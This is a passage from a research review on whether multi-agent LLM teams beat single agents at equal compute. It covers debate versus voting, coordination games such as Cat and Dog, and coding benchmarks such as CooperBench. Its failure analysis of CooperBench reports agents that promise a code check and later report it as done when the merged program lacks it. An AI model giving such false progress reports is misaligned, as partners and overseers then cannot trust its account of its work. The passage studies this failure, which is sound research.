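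In this model, every answer counts as one more vote, regardless of the argument behind it. If agents could recognise the better argument, debate would move them towards the right answer. Choi and colleagues imitated that ability by locking in any correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. This raised Qwen's average to 0.829 after five rounds, but it requires knowing the answers in advance. They also tried a version that needs no answer key, in which agents kept any answer that agreed with the previous round's majority. It reached 0.763 after two rounds of revision, slightly below Qwen's 0.769 with a plain vote.

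### How many samples does a debate cost?

Choi and colleagues' vote was much cheaper than their debate. To find a vote of equal cost, take the token formula from the first section and divide it by the cost of one sample. With *K* agents that each answer *T* times, and with *r* as the share of a sample's tokens that belong to the answer rather than the prompt, the number of samples is

*k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r*.

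For five agents that answer three times each, this gives *k* = 15 + 40*r*. If prompts and answers are both 500 tokens, *r* is 0.5 and the debate uses as much compute as 35 samples. If prompts are instead 1,500 tokens, *r* is 0.25 and *k* falls to 25.

The first term counts the 15 calls, and the second counts the tokens that agents spend reading one another's answers. A vote over 15 samples would therefore match the number of calls but not the total compute. The formula assumes that each agent reads only the other agents' latest messages. If each agent instead reads all earlier messages in every round, including its own, the total becomes 15 + 75*r*, or about 53 samples if prompts and answers are 500 tokens each.

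### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this accounting to the published tables of nine studies, which cover 516 team configurations. Five of the studies report both a single pass and a sampled baseline, giving 318 pairs of comparisons. Teams beat the single pass in 123 of these pairs, but in 53 of those the lead disappeared against the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the single pass had been large enough to distinguish from chance variation.

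Across 474 comparisons with sampled or matched baselines, teams scored 0.042 lower on average and failed to beat the baseline in 74% of cases. The average difference was −0.051 against sampled baselines and −0.012 against matched ones. The matched average comes from only two studies, one of them by Kim and colleagues. Another study used published plots to compare accuracy at roughly equal cost and found that teams scored 0.020 higher, but this result is based on two configurations.

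The teams in this collection scored lower on average than even a single pass, with a difference of −0.032. One paper supplies half of those comparisons, and counting each study equally shrinks the difference to about −0.01. The result against sampled and matched baselines depends less on how the studies are weighted. The average difference there is about −0.038 when the eight studies count equally and −0.029 when the largest paper is left out.

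The audit's only author chose the first five of its nine studies without a search protocol, and six of the nine were designed to test multi-agent claims sceptically. The averages therefore describe only these nine studies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also calculated that adding two hypothetical studies with moderately favourable results would make the pooled disadvantage statistically indistinguishable from zero.

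### Debate and voting at equal token cost

An experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems by measuring every call. It uses Llama 3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Every agent receives the whole question. In the "mixture of agents" in the table, five agents read a first set of answers and write new ones, which a final agent combines.

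| Strategy | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate, five agents answering three times | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Debate with messages taken from other questions | 55.0% | 19,144 |
| Debate with votes weighted by stated confidence | 51.6% | 19,761 |
| Mixture of agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |

The debate beat a single answer by 16 points. In the equation, compute accounts for +17.3 points of that difference and coordination for −1.5. Part of the difference does not reflect better reasoning, because unreadable answers counted as wrong. The scoring program could not read about 16% of the single answers, often because the model ran out of tokens, compared with 4% of the calls in the debate.

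Debate scored an estimated 1.5 points below voting, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 points above. The experiment therefore does not show that debate is worse than voting, but it makes an advantage for debate of more than 3.5 points unlikely. The debate used about as much compute as 22 samples, and the researcher had originally drawn only 16. Extending the pool to 24 samples changed the estimate to 2.6 points below voting, again with an interval that includes zero. The mixture of agents was clearly worse than voting with the same compute, by about seven points.

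In the control version with irrelevant messages, agents made as many calls and read about as much text as in the real debate, but the text concerned other questions. They scored only 1.7 points lower, so most of the debate's gain over a single answer did not depend on the content of the messages. Stopping after the first round and taking a vote would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered the score by an estimated 0.8 points, plus or minus about four points.

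Debate did make the agents agree more often. After debate, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. The vote over the first answers was about as accurate as the debate, so the main drawback of this agreement was that it often removed a warning sign. When independent samples disagree, a user can see that an answer may be wrong.

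An eight-billion-parameter model is far weaker than current leading models, and a stronger model might make better use of another agent's argument. The agents also had nothing to share on these questions except their own reasoning. In a separate test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among agents, and debate beat voting, but both were less accurate than random guessing.

### The data processing argument

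Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect little from communication when one agent could have read everything itself. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* all the material available to a single agent, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of *C*. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

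*I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*,

where *I(Y; X)* measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Processing material can discard information about the answer but cannot create any.

In the pricing example, *C* would include agent A's complete patch, and *M* would be A's summary of it. If the summary leaves out the rule about clearing the cache, an agent that reads only the summary may never discover the rule, but an agent with the full patch still can. The proof relies on the fact that an agent with *C* could write the same summary itself and then decide exactly as the team would. Its lowest possible error rate therefore cannot be higher than the team's.

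The argument requires that everything in the messages comes from material that the single agent also has, so it does not cover a team in which one agent has searched a database that the single agent cannot reach. It also assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Actual models overlook facts in long texts and make mistakes even when they have all the evidence, which is why longer reasoning and repeated samples help at all. Communication is another way of using compute on the same evidence. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the theorem therefore does not determine whether debate or voting will be more accurate with the same amount of compute, and this has to be tested by experiment.

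### Equal budgets for reasoning

Tran and Kiela ran such an experiment on questions that require linking several facts. They took the questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, using only four-link questions from MuSiQue. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They matched the number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers.

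A single agent received the whole budget in one call. Five kinds of team divided it:

- In the sequential team, a planner breaks the question into steps, workers carry them out in order, and another agent combines the results.
- In the subtask team, workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- In the role team, two agents solve the whole question, one collects facts and one looks for pitfalls.
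- In the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other before another agent gives the final answer.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge chooses one answer.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two collections.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
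| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

Most teams beat the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela set this result aside because no system could reason usefully within that limit. The single agent had the highest average at every larger budget. Its lead over the best team was 3 points at 1,000 tokens but only 0.3 points at 10,000, which is too small to support the claim that single agents are better at large budgets.

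The gap closed as the budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens because the single agent gained less than one point, while the role team gained 4 points and the ensemble almost 9. At the smaller budget, each of the role team's four agents received only 250 tokens. The larger budget probably helped by letting each agent finish its own reasoning, which is a gain in individual performance. The sequential team, whose workers depend most on messages from earlier steps, gained less than one point.

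Tran and Kiela limited how much the models could think but did not make them use the full limit. The single agent generally used far fewer thinking tokens than the teams, so the teams did more reasoning, and reading one another's messages did not count toward their limit. A single agent doing as well as the teams under these conditions is strong evidence against a gain from communication. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google's interface does not report thinking tokens precisely.

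Teams sometimes did better than single agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens, debate scored 0.470 and the single agent 0.419. When Tran and Kiela made the single agent think longer by prompting it to list ambiguities in the question and compare interpretations before answering, its score rose to 0.455, which removed most of debate's apparent advantage.

### When the single agent loses track

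The theory also predicts an exception when a single agent can use only a damaged version of its context. The data processing inequality then no longer guarantees that the agent has more information than the team's messages contain, so a team that filters the material in stages might recover facts that one agent would miss.

Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, at a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. They damaged the input by deleting some of its tokens, masking them, replacing them with random ones, or adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. With 30% of the tokens masked or replaced, the single agent still did better than the sequential team. At 70% the team did better, most clearly with random replacement.

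The other two kinds of damage did not produce this reversal. The single agent kept a small lead at the heaviest level of deletion, and it stayed ahead throughout when the researchers added irrelevant sentences. That last condition most resembles ordinary work, in which an agent reads long documents that are mostly irrelevant, whereas few users submit text in which 70% of the words are random. The experiment shows that the predicted exception exists but gives little reason to expect it in ordinary question answering.

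### Buying more compute through a team

*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of experiment. A budget-matched experiment tests which system best uses a fixed amount of compute. A natural-execution experiment lets each system use as much compute as it normally would, then weighs its accuracy against its cost. A company building a product may care more about the second comparison than about whether a single agent could use the same budget equally well.

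Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team whose main advantage was its capacity to use more compute. A lead agent plans a search and sends other agents to investigate different parts at the same time, each with its own context. On the company's internal evaluation, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent failed with a slow, step-by-step search.

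The team also used much more compute. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. This implies that a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. In the company's analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

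The 80% and 90.2% figures come from different evaluations, so we can't conclude that tokens caused 80% of the gain. The 80% figure is also a correlation, and harder questions or more persistent agents could affect both token use and success. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem." One agent has a limited context and searches largely in sequence, so it may be unable to use as many tokens within a reasonable time. Starting several agents at once and letting each use several tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

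Extra compute doesn't always give a team an advantage. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which an automatic search tuned both a single agent and a team with three roles. When both used the same total number of model calls, the team did not significantly outperform the single agent. Even when the team received two to three times as much compute, both scored 0.739. By contrast, Anthropic's task of finding hundreds of board members divides into separate searches, so a team can make good use of extra compute.

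### Losing to a vote is not the same as failing to coordinate

If a debate does worse than a vote that uses the same amount of compute, its messages were not worth the tokens, but the agents may still have coordinated well. They may have read every message, reported their reasoning accurately and corrected some of one another's mistakes, even though using the same tokens for 20 more samples would have produced a slightly better answer. On MMLU-Pro, every agent had the whole question and could have answered it alone, so there were no separate parts of the work that could fail to fit together.

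Identifying a coordination failure requires evidence from inside the runs. Tran and Kiela examined one set of Gemini 2.5 Flash results in which the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer, so the team may have lost it while passing work along. In the other 101, the correct answer never appeared in the team's reasoning. The planner might have divided the question badly, or a worker might have lacked a fact, and the final score does not show which happened. The correct answer also appeared in the single agent's reasoning but not in its final answer on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

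In the pricing example, by contrast, the merged program's failure is a coordination failure however much compute the two patches took. Voting over several versions of B's patch would not fix it, so voting is not a suitable baseline. A fairer comparison gives one agent both jobs and as many tokens as the pair used. If that agent succeeds more often, dividing the work was a poor use of the budget, but the result does not show whether a larger budget would help the pair coordinate.

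## Does more reasoning by each agent reduce coordination failures?

A developer can add compute to an existing team of agents without changing its structure by letting each agent reason longer before it acts. Longer reasoning might help an agent predict more accurately what its partner knows and will do. The agent might also check more, for instance by rereading a partner's message or comparing a partner's claim with the files.

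Longer reasoning is less obviously useful when several choices are equally good and the agents only need to make the same one. When agents A and B in the pricing example make incompatible assumptions about how old prices leave the cache, more time to think may just give each agent better arguments for its own design. Longer reasoning also can't give B a fact that only A has seen.

### A signal with two possible meanings

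Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, isolate this problem in a small game called Cat and Dog. Two players, Alice and Bob, stand on either side of a wall and share one score. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice moves first and has four options:

- remove the wall, which costs 5 points
- turn on a light bulb on Bob's side, which is free
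- leave the bulb off, which is also free
- end the game for 1 point.

Bob can then guess, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline and get half a point.

If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so they score 10 − 5 = 5. If both players understand "light on" to mean cat and "light off" to mean dog, or both understand the reverse, they score 10. The rules favour neither convention, and the players cannot talk beforehand.

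Let *p* be the probability that Bob reads the signal as Alice meant it. If he always guesses, the expected score from signalling is

*10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10*.

If Bob is equally likely to hold either convention, *p* is 0.5 and signalling yields 0 on average, less than Alice would get by ending the game. Signalling beats removing the wall only when *p* is above 0.75. Longer reasoning therefore helps if it makes Alice notice that she has no grounds for such confidence, but hurts if it persuades her that her own convention is the obvious one.

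In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that it had no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but chose "light on" to mean cat, reasoning that people usually match an action with the first option on a list. GPT-5.2 concluded that "light on" naturally meant dog, because a light is an active warning. Both arguments are reasonable, but they led to different meanings, so the pair lost 10 points.

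### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself. Cross-play pairs independently developed agents that have agreed no convention beforehand. Because Alice and Bob have different jobs, Hayler and colleagues average the two ways of assigning the roles:

*cross-play score = ½ × (score with i as Alice and j as Bob + score with j as Alice and i as Bob)*.

Suppose agent *i* always uses "light on" for cat and agent *j* always uses it for dog. Each scores 10 with a copy of itself, but they score −10 with each other. A developer who tests an agent only with copies of itself would see a perfect score and miss this failure.

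The gap is clear when models write a complete program for both roles instead of choosing one move at a time, as Hayler and colleagues had five models do. The average score was 9.75 when Alice's and Bob's moves came from the same program. It fell to 2.41 when the moves came from separate programs by the same model, and to −0.51 when they came from programs by different models. Gemini 3 Pro used the same convention every time, so its programs scored 10 with one another but −1.63 with those of other models. Claude Opus 4.5 was less consistent, and its separately written programs scored −7.50 together.

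Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy did not solve the problem either. Choosing one move at a time, it removed the wall in about 75% of cases with the original prompt. When told that an identical model would play Bob, it removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Bob can't infer the animal from a light that is always on, so even a copy would guess right only half the time.

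### Raising the reasoning effort

Hayler and colleagues varied reasoning effort within five models. For two smaller ones, they report the average score over 100 games at each setting, with its standard error.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.23 ± 0.56 | 0.97 ± 0.81 | 0.86 ± 0.91 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.20 ± 0.98 | −0.75 ± 0.99 | 0.41 ± 0.99 |

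Hayler and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort goes with worse coordination in both GPT-5 mini and Grok, because the agents more often imagined a shared convention and assumed their partner would follow it. The evidence is moderately good for GPT-5 mini, whose score fell by 2.4 points from low to high effort, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. Grok's scores are too noisy to establish a decline. Hayler and colleagues label both sets of scores as cross-play, but Grok's medium-effort result is identical to the self-play result they report elsewhere. Each pair therefore probably consisted of two copies of the same model, and more effort may affect pairs of different models differently.

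Three stronger models moved in the other direction. Here the researchers recorded how often each model, playing Alice, removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

The rise for Claude Opus 5 is far too large to be due to chance. Grok 4.5 improved mostly between low and medium effort. The change for GPT-5.6 Sol is small enough that it may be noise.

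These percentages describe Alice's choices, so they are not comparable with the smaller models' scores. If Alice doesn't know her partner's convention, and signalling earns 0 points on average while removing the wall earns 5, the expected score is roughly five times the share of games in which she removes the wall. By that estimate, high effort raises the expected score from 0 to 3.7 for Claude Opus 5, from 1.3 to about 2.5 for Grok 4.5, and from 0.3 to about 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 always signalled, which could still earn 10 points with a copy that read the light the same way.

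Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, two small open models, played well when they reasoned before choosing and markedly worse with reasoning switched off. The researchers sampled choices in one condition and calculated them from the model's token probabilities in the other, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that some reasoning can be necessary even where more does not reliably help.

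Reasoning about a partner works best when only one interpretation of their action makes sense. In another of the games, Bob controls a lever that will release either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice knows which. She can jump before he decides whether to pull it. A rational Alice would jump only if the lever releases a trampoline, so Bob can infer from her jump that it is safe to pull. Several models used this reasoning to write programs that cooperated with those written by other models, whereas agents trained with common reinforcement-learning methods usually learn never to jump and never to pull. The light bulb in Cat and Dog has no such built-in meaning. Hayler and colleagues did not vary effort in the lever game, but this difference between the games may explain why extra reasoning might help in some coordination problems and fail in others.

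### When the stronger model is the worse partner

A more capable model does not necessarily make the safer choice. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but the newer and generally stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did so in at most 11% at any effort setting. When Qwen3-14B saw a dog, it removed the wall in more than 95% of cases. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has roughly a trillion parameters to Qwen3-14B's 14 billion, turned the light on regardless of the animal. When it played Bob, it took a lit bulb to mean cat. Two copies of this model would therefore be right only when the animal was a cat, and would score 0 on average. These results are consistent with the weak correlation between capability and group output in the simulated company of Yadav and colleagues.

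The rankings also depend on wording. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think did so less often. Translating the problem into German also changed the models' choices. Neither change affected the payoffs, so a model that had fully solved the problem would have made the same choices in every version. Qwen3-14B's good result in the original version may be partly due to its wording.

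### Picking the same option without talking

In Cat and Dog, a cautious player can avoid relying on a convention, but in many coordination problems the agents have to guess which option will stand out to their partner. Economists call such an option a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested focal points using 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A typical question offers five options, such as five times of the week, and rewards two players only if they choose the same one.

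They measured agreement with a coordination index. If *n* players answer, and *m<sub>j</sub>* of them choose option *j*, the probability that two randomly selected players match is

*Σ m<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>j</sub> − 1) / n(n − 1)*.

Multiplying by the number of options gives a score of about 1 for random choices. With five options, unanimous agreement scores 5, and an even split between two options scores about 2.5.

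Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, two open models from OpenAI, and found no clear improvement in coordination at higher settings. They had expected more reasoning to help because earlier work found that people coordinate better when they can think more about the task. At higher settings, the larger model often produced a long rationale that ended in choosing whichever option came first. This rule fails because the experimenters shuffled the list, so players could see different options first.

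Some of the long rationales led to obscure choices. One Nottingham question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's choice mostly picked 2000, which stands out as the start of a new millennium. When GPT-oss-120B was prompted to think like someone from Nottingham and run at high effort, it often chose 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. In a question about colours, it chose red because that is the club's colour. Aharon and colleagues describe these as examples and do not report how often such choices occurred. An obscure choice is harmless if every player makes it, so two copies of the model that both think of the football club will match, but a copy that does so will not match a person who thinks of the millennium.

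In a bargaining game from the same study, using a larger model helped much more than increasing reasoning effort. Two players see a board of disks, each worth some points. Without communicating, each player decides who should get each disk. If they agree, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. GPT-oss played against recorded choices by university students. With a plain prompt, the two players' combined payoff averaged 53.1 at low effort, 55.1 at medium and 53.6 at high. Replacing the 20-billion-parameter model with the 120-billion-parameter one raised it from 47.3 to 60.6. Almost all of that gain went to the human player, because the larger model caused fewer disputes while earning about the same itself.

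### Resolving conflicting reports

An agent in a real workplace can often look up the answer. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 computer tasks in which messages from other agents conflict with the evidence. In one, an agent that has read an outdated cache reports that a software release succeeded, while the live dashboard shows that the new version is failing. The agent under test has to inspect the dashboard, restore the earlier version, and then release any shared locks or hand work to another agent. It passes only if it satisfies every required check, and most models are limited to 20 steps.

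Extra reasoning is more likely to help on these tasks because the evidence that settles each dispute is available. Lai and colleagues ran ten models at three effort settings. The last column of the table gives the increase in the total cost of the 600 tasks from low to high effort.

| Model | Pass rate, low | Pass rate, medium | Pass rate, high | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5% | 25.3% | 25.2% | 42% |
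| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.3% | 23.8% | 22.8% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% | 17.7% | 19.8% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.5% | 21.5% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 20.2% | 18.5% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 30% |

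Raising reasoning effort from low to high improved five models by a statistically significant amount, did not significantly change four, and made one significantly worse. Most of the gains were small. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 points, but Claude Opus 5 gained less than 2 points while costing 42% more, and it had already reached its best result at medium effort.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse at high reasoning effort than at low effort because it kept rereading files and searching messages until it ran out of steps. It reached the 20-step limit on 39% of tasks at low effort and 89% at high effort. When Lai and colleagues doubled the limit to 40, its high-effort pass rate rose from 3% to 13%, about the same as its low-effort rate with 20 steps. Extra reasoning can therefore worsen performance when an agent has a limited number of steps and uses them up investigating.

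It is less clear that the gains in the other models came from better coordination. Pass rates could also rise because agents read images more accurately or edit files more carefully, which are individual skills. The benchmark has no conflict-free versions of the tasks, so its results cannot be used to separate these explanations. The other agents' messages are also fixed records, so no live partner can misread what the tested agent does.

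The checks at the end of each task come closer to measuring coordination. At high effort, every model failed 58% to 72% of the required closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock or handing over a task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall pass rate, at 28.7%, but often stopped before completing these actions even though it rarely ran out of steps. Many of these failures therefore remain at high effort, but the figures do not show whether low effort would have been worse.

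### Why a correlation across models can mislead

Lai and colleagues also compared the ten models at high effort. Models that devoted a larger share of their output tokens to reasoning tended to pass fewer tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.915. The correlation between the number of reasoning tokens per task and tasks passed was −0.697. (One passage in the paper gives −0.697 as the correlation for the share, but the paper's results for individual models confirm the figures as given here.) Taken alone, these correlations suggest that reasoning causes failure.

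However, the models differ in many other ways, and their reasoning shares almost group them by developer. Reasoning made up between 9% and 36% of the output of the three Claude models, between 44% and 58% for the three GPT models, and between 72% and 91% for the four Gemini models. Anything else that makes one developer's models better at these tasks would produce much the same correlation. Causation could also run the other way, since a model may keep reasoning because it cannot find the answer.

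Comparing effort levels within one model removes most of these differences, because the training and the tasks stay the same. When Claude Sonnet 5 went from low to high effort, reasoning rose from 11% to 36% of its output and its pass rate rose from 13.8% to 20.8%, the opposite of the pattern across models. Sonnet was also called about 11 times per task at high effort, compared with 8 at low effort, so part of the gain may have come from taking more actions.

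### Instructions about how to coordinate

If agents fail because they rely on private conventions, their developers could agree in advance on a principle that discourages this. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short "coordination-friendly definition" and added it to every agent's prompt. The definition, which doesn't mention cats, dogs or walls, tells an agent to reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks for this by asking whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, or whether two players in identical positions could swap roles.

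In Cat and Dog, four models playing in all 16 combinations of Alice and Bob averaged 3.3 points without the principles. They averaged 4.3 when shown examples of successful play in three other games, though this gain may be chance because each combination played only five games. With the principles, the agents always removed the wall and every combination scored exactly 5.

The same caution lowers scores when a convention would have worked. In a ten-round version of the game, players can learn a convention by trial. Even a pair that misreads the first signal and loses 10 points can then earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 80. Choosing the equivalent of removing the wall every time yields only 50. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, but with them, both scored 50.

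Principles against arbitrary roles also cause failures when one agent has to go first. In one game, two players must cross a fragile bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% with the principles, because each agent waited for the other to step onto the bridge. The principles also did not improve results in a small version of the card game Hanabi, where players often disagreed about what a hint meant.

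*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* (Meireles, Bhati and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions can determine whether stronger models are better teammates. The study paired models of different sizes in Collab-Overcooked, a game in which agents cook together, and varied the scaffold, which is the part of the harness that presents the task to a model and tells it how to take part. When the scaffold clearly explained how to collaborate, larger models did better in both self-play and cross-play. Without that explanation, the models struggled to develop effective methods, and size no longer predicted performance. A benchmark that tests only one scaffold may therefore give a misleading answer about whether more capable models coordinate better.

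The study varied model size, not reasoning effort, but GPT-5 mini shows a similar pattern for effort in Cat and Dog. Without the principles, its average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. With them, it rose from 4.47 to 4.92, a gain of about three standard errors. Extra reasoning appears to have helped when the agent had a rule to apply, and otherwise to have made it more likely to assume a convention that its partner did not share. This result covers one model in one game, and most of the improvement came from the principles, which had already brought the score close to the safe score of 5 at low effort.

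## Does more communication between agents reduce failures?

If a caching rule exists only in agent A's files, agent B cannot work it out by reasoning, but A could tell B about it in a message. The message uses compute when A writes it and again when B reads it, and it often takes up a step in which an agent could have edited code or run a test. It is worth sending only if it changes what B does.

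A's warning can keep the customer from getting an outdated price only if four steps succeed. A has to notice that its rule matters to B and tell B about it. B has to read the message before finishing its own patch, believe it, and act on it by clearing the cache. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has, all four succeed only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Repeating the message makes B more likely to read it, but doesn't help if B reads the rule and then writes its function as before.

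### What agents give up in order to talk

*The Cost of Coordination* compared single ChatGPT-4o agents with teams of two on situation puzzles, in which players ask a host questions until they can explain a strange event. The teams asked about a wider range of possibilities but were significantly less accurate. Their questions were as good as the single agents', but they asked the host fewer because they were talking to each other instead.

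A statistical model attributed 47% of the teams' shortfall to these missing questions. The other 53% remained after accounting for the number and quality of questions, which may mean that the teams had trouble combining the host's answers into one explanation. Doubling the time limit let both teams and single agents ask more questions, but the ratio between them stayed the same. The model is old, and the 47% is an estimate because the experimenters varied the time limit rather than the number of questions directly.

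### Two coding agents, one program

CooperBench, the benchmark by Khatua and colleagues, tests communication on work that resembles the pricing example. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source code repositories. Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same version of a program. For instance, one agent might change how a program saves images while the other adds backups to the same code. Each agent sees only its own feature, works in its own copy of the files, and can take at most 100 actions. Either agent can message the other at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt.

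When both agents have finished, software merges their patches and runs the tests for both features. A small model first resolves trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation. For every group of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, so a compatible pair of patches always exists. Agents rarely produce such a pair by accident, because the reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77% of tasks.

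Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to build both features. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty, partly because a single agent also failed most of the hardest tasks, so a pair couldn't do much worse on those.

To find out what the messages contributed, Khatua and colleagues ran the pairs again without the messaging tool. None of the five models did significantly better with messages than without them. The agents had certainly used the tool. They spent as many as 20% of their steps on communication, divided about equally between plans, questions and progress updates. (This is a share of steps, and the share of tokens may differ.)

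The messages did significantly reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two patches change the same lines in incompatible ways, in four of the five models. Since the success rate hardly changed, many of the programs that now merged cleanly must have failed their tests instead. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination, which is agreeing on who edits which lines, from semantic coordination, which is agreeing on what the code should do. In one run, two agents agreed on exact line ranges but never discussed the parameter values their code would use. The pricing example is also a semantic failure, since the two patches merge without a conflict.

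### Why the messages did not prevent failures

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent hears exactly where its partner will insert new code, then writes its own part as if that code will not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and later reports it as done, but the merged program doesn't contain it |
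| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which of two approaches its partner prefers and gets no reply, so both carry on with their own assumptions |

Only communication failures happen at the start of the chain, where agents disclose information and read messages. In expectation failures, the receiver got the information but did not use it. Commitment failures add to the four steps the requirement that a message remain true until the merge. A partner who reads and believes a false progress report is worse off than one who ignores it. With only 50 runs, each share is uncertain by 12 to 14 percentage points either way, so the order of the three causes is not firmly established.

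Larger teams did worse in a small follow-up test on 46 easier tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brings its own feature, success would decline somewhat even without coordination problems, because every feature has to pass. If features passed independently at the 83% rate that the two-agent result implies, success would be 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The measured decline is steeper, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

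The agents in these experiments ran on models from 2025. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the later Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. A single agent passed 26 and an ordinary pair passed 13, still half as many. A pair whose harness enforced agreed working rules passed 28, more than double the ordinary pair's result but too close to the single agent's to show an advantage over it.

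Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken when they scored the full benchmark. If neither single agents nor pairs can solve those tasks, the original success rates are too low, but the roughly two-to-one ratio between the two rates would not change.

### When discussion lowers accuracy

Coding agents mostly exchange plans, while agents in a debate exchange answers. Each additional round of debate can lead an agent to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the point at which the harm outweighs the benefit.

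Let *p* be the expected share of agents that are right before a round. During the round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Afterwards the share is

*p + (1 − p)a − pb*.

The change is therefore *a − p(a + b)*, which is negative whenever

*p > a / (a + b)*.

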